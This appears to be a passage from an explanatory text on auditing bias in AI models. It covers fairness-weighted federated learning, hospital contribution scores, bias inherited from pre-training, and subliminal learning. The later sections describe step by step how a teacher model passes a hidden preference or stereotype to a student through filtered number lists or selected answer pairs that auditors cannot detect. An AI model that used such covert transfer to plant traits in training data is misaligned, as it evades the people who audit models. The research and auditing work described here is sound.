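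Bias against small groups is hard to measure even without noise. *FairFedMed* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) divided 16,681 patients from an American eye hospital among three simulated sites and set aside a fifth for testing. Only 1.6 percent of the patients preferred to speak Spanish, which leaves an average of about 18 in each site's test. Groups can also be too broad. *HIV-PrivFed*, which audits a model of HIV risk city by city, warns that a city's overall figure can hide disparities among its residents. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* (Mir, Abbas and Lee, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that 22 addressed differences between patient groups, but only four considered people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Few of the 38 reported using a model in real clinical care.

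### Changing how the server combines updates

A server can try to reduce bias by giving less weight to participants whose models are more biased. In the method that Trivedi and colleagues propose for banks and other lenders, each participant's share of the average is

share of participant k = (η − Fₖ) / Σ (η − Fⱼ)

Here Fₖ is the size of the participant's local gap, from 0 to 1, and η is a number slightly above 1 that keeps every share positive. Suppose three lenders have gaps of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.22, and η is 1.01. The most biased lender then gets about 9 percent of the influence instead of a third.

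Trivedi and colleagues tested this method against a participant that deliberately trained a biased but accurate model. On data about Taiwanese borrowers, the method gave that participant 41 to 54 percent less weight than a control that ignored the size of each dataset. But no method was consistently the fairest on ordinary data, and this one offered no protection when the honest participants were already unfair. It also depends on participants reporting their own gaps truthfully.

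Reporting the gaps reveals to the server which institutions' models are more biased, but nothing about an individual. It may still weaken privacy slightly. In *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2025), putting more emphasis on fairness slightly raised the success of attacks that test whether someone's record was in the training data, even with encryption. *Enhancing segmentation fairness through curriculum learning and progressive loss* reports that fairness-weighted averaging, combined with changes to training, narrowed the gaps between groups in the analysis of radiographs, but that versions with noise added for stronger privacy performed worse.

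This kind of weighting faces a further objection in medicine. The hospital with the largest gap may also treat most of the patients the model serves badly, and giving it less weight would reduce those patients' influence on the model.

Li and colleagues instead gave each demographic group its own small set of adjustable weights. They scored how well the model recognised glaucoma on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. At two of the three sites, their method scored 72.7 and 71.0 for Black patients, compared with 70.8 and 68.2 for a method that ignored fairness. White patients gained at least as much, so the gap of about 8 points between the two groups did not shrink at either site. The method also requires each patient's group, so a hospital using it would have to record race and give it to the model.

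### Estimating each hospital's contribution

To find out which hospital introduced a problem, a developer could remove each one's update in turn:

contribution of hospital k = performance of the shared model − performance without k's update

Many federations prevent this with secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of the updates, because a single update can leak information about patients. Each hospital would then have to evaluate its own update, since no one else can see it.

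*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring each hospital using the other hospitals' tests. It compares this score with the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a hospital to every possible combination of the others. Calculating the Shapley value exactly for nine hospitals means training a model for each of hundreds of combinations. The table shows how closely the two scores that need less computation matched the Shapley ranking of nine simulated hospitals, where 1 is a perfect match.

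| Images | Removing one's own update | Scores from the other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Skin | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Brain | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Tissue samples | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Under the new method, a hospital can't inflate its own score and reveals only a few test results to the server. However, a hospital can get credit without contributing anything. In a three-hospital example from Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, a hospital whose data never improved the model still got a quarter of the credit.

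These scores also measure usefulness rather than bias. So does *FedCMC*, which rates hospitals by local accuracy and by how many records remain after it removes redundant ones. A hospital with excellent records of mostly white patients could do well on both. A developer could adapt the removal test to measure the gap between groups instead of accuracy, but would need a shared test set that recorded each patient's group. If every hospital undertreated Black patients' pain, removing any one hospital would hardly change the model, much like deleting one "she" sentence in the ten-sentence example.

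### Biases inherited from a downloaded model

The glaucoma model that Li and colleagues built has another hidden source of bias. It starts from CLIP and leaves most of CLIP's weights unchanged, and OpenAI never released CLIP's training data. Even if all three sites opened their records, nobody could examine everything the model had learned from.

Anyone who builds on an open-weight model has this problem. The developer has the original weights and the new fine-tuning data, so it can test the model before and after fine-tuning to see what changed. In the invented example about women engineers, this comparison would be enough to recognise pipeline C, but not to tell A from B.

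*Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* tested how a bias in pre-training data can persist when a model is put to a new use. It compared two models whose pre-training images came from patients of very different ages.

| Age of patients | Model 1's pre-training data | Model 2's pre-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 27.9% | 1.5% |
| 40 to 70 | 68.5% | 46.7% |
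| Over 70 | 3.6% | 51.8% |

The researchers then used both models to detect diabetic eye disease. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, model 1 scored 0.073 higher than model 2 on young patients and 0.047 lower on old ones. The two scored about the same on middle-aged patients, who were common in both collections. Any other differences between the collections could explain these results only if they followed the same age pattern.

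In that test, the researchers kept the pre-trained weights fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top, which gave the inherited gap the best chance of persisting. More thorough fine-tuning might have reduced it. Still, a clinic that downloaded model 1 and found that it worked badly for older patients could easily blame its own images, because it couldn't examine any others.

### Learning a preference from numbers

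A developer can also train on data that other models wrote, which it can read in full. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that such data can pass on a trait that no reader would notice. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment step by step:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of numbers such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
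2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a "student" on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names the cat. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and, for some animals, in the open-weight Qwen2.5 7B.

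The strength of subliminal learning depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher. A student named the cat 3 percent of the time when they adjusted all its weights, and 87 percent of the time when they used the most restricted form of LoRA, a popular method that trains only a small set of added weights. They also strengthened the effect by penalising large changes to the weights and by adding more data. These results count against the earlier conclusion by Nief and colleagues that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, and they mean a developer can't rule it out by avoiding LoRA.

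Nief and colleagues have stronger evidence that the effect is fragile. They trained a student model on the outputs of a teacher model that favored wolves, using Qwen's default hidden instructions. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers under the same instructions but in only 12.9 percent without them, compared with 8.9 percent before training. An auditor who tested the student without those instructions would have seen almost no effect.

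### Does the student need the same starting model?

Cloud and colleagues argued that subliminal learning depends on both models starting with the same weights. When they do, training one to imitate numbers the other generated also moves it towards the other's preferences. They found no transfer between models that had started with different weights.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) has since shown that a shared start is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo tried many training settings on small Pythia models and counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did. The last column shows the typical increase among those students only.

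| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect was far weaker when the two models did not start from the same weights, and it may disappear in larger models from different families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals in models of about 7 billion weights and found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. A developer who trains on outputs from another company's model is therefore at much less risk than one who trains on text from a model with the same initial weights.

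### Why reading the data is not enough

A preference for cats is harmless, but the same process can spread stereotypes. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that fine-tuning on stories that never mentioned a group could still make three models more biased against it. At the peak, the models' average scores on a standard stereotype test had risen by 16 to 25 points. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that preferences can also pass between models that handle images.

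In a corpus audit, people or classifiers look for material they can recognise, such as a slur or a shortage of women among the engineers, and a list of numbers contains neither. Tang and colleagues did find a visible trace in Pythia. When they replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that used each number about as often as the teacher had, students still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the preference. An auditor could have noticed that some numbers were unusually frequent, but could not have known that they were linked to a preference for an animal. In OLMo, the random lists passed on only 5 to 36 percent, so most of the signal was not in how often each number appeared.

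Even knowing which trait to look for may not help. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes develop a preference similar to the teacher's but not identical.

The same lists can give one model a strong preference and leave another unchanged, so nobody can certify a dataset as unbiased without considering which model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) planted a preference in the teacher with a steering vector and found that the gradients of the teacher's data were correlated with that vector. An auditor might use this correlation to detect a hidden preference, but would need a model's weights as well as the data.

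### Models that filter and write training data

Developers now use models to prepare datasets that are much larger and more ordinary than lists of numbers. Alibaba, for example, used its Qwen2 assistants to filter and balance the pre-training data for Qwen2.5, and had two of them write some of it. Gupta and colleagues gave this use of Qwen2 as a possible cause of the unusual behaviour of Qwen2.5's base model, which switched to the suggested wrong answer 5,580 times. The other four base models did so between 11 and 280 times.

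Subliminal learning is not the most likely explanation, because any hidden signal should have been weak unless Qwen2.5 started from Qwen2's weights. Text written by an assistant may also contain many visible examples of deferring to a user, which an auditor with the corpus could search for and count.

Filtering is harder to audit because humans may have written all the text that remains. Feng and colleagues studied a method that passes on a preference without the teacher writing anything. It starts with existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and keeps the pairs where an instruction such as "You love owls" most increases the teacher's leaning towards the preferred answer. Students trained on these pairs can acquire the instructed preference. Alibaba was presumably selecting for quality rather than trying to spread a trait, so any such effect in Qwen2.5 would probably be much smaller.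 But an auditor who read only the selected text could not rule it out.

Tang and colleagues found that testing the teacher for bias before using it helps but isn't sufficient. In one experiment, they gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents about how much people love bears, then trained students to match the teachers' word probabilities. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the beginning left the teachers' preference about as strong, but their students picked up much less of it. Two teachers can therefore get the same score on a bias test and pass on very different amounts of bias.
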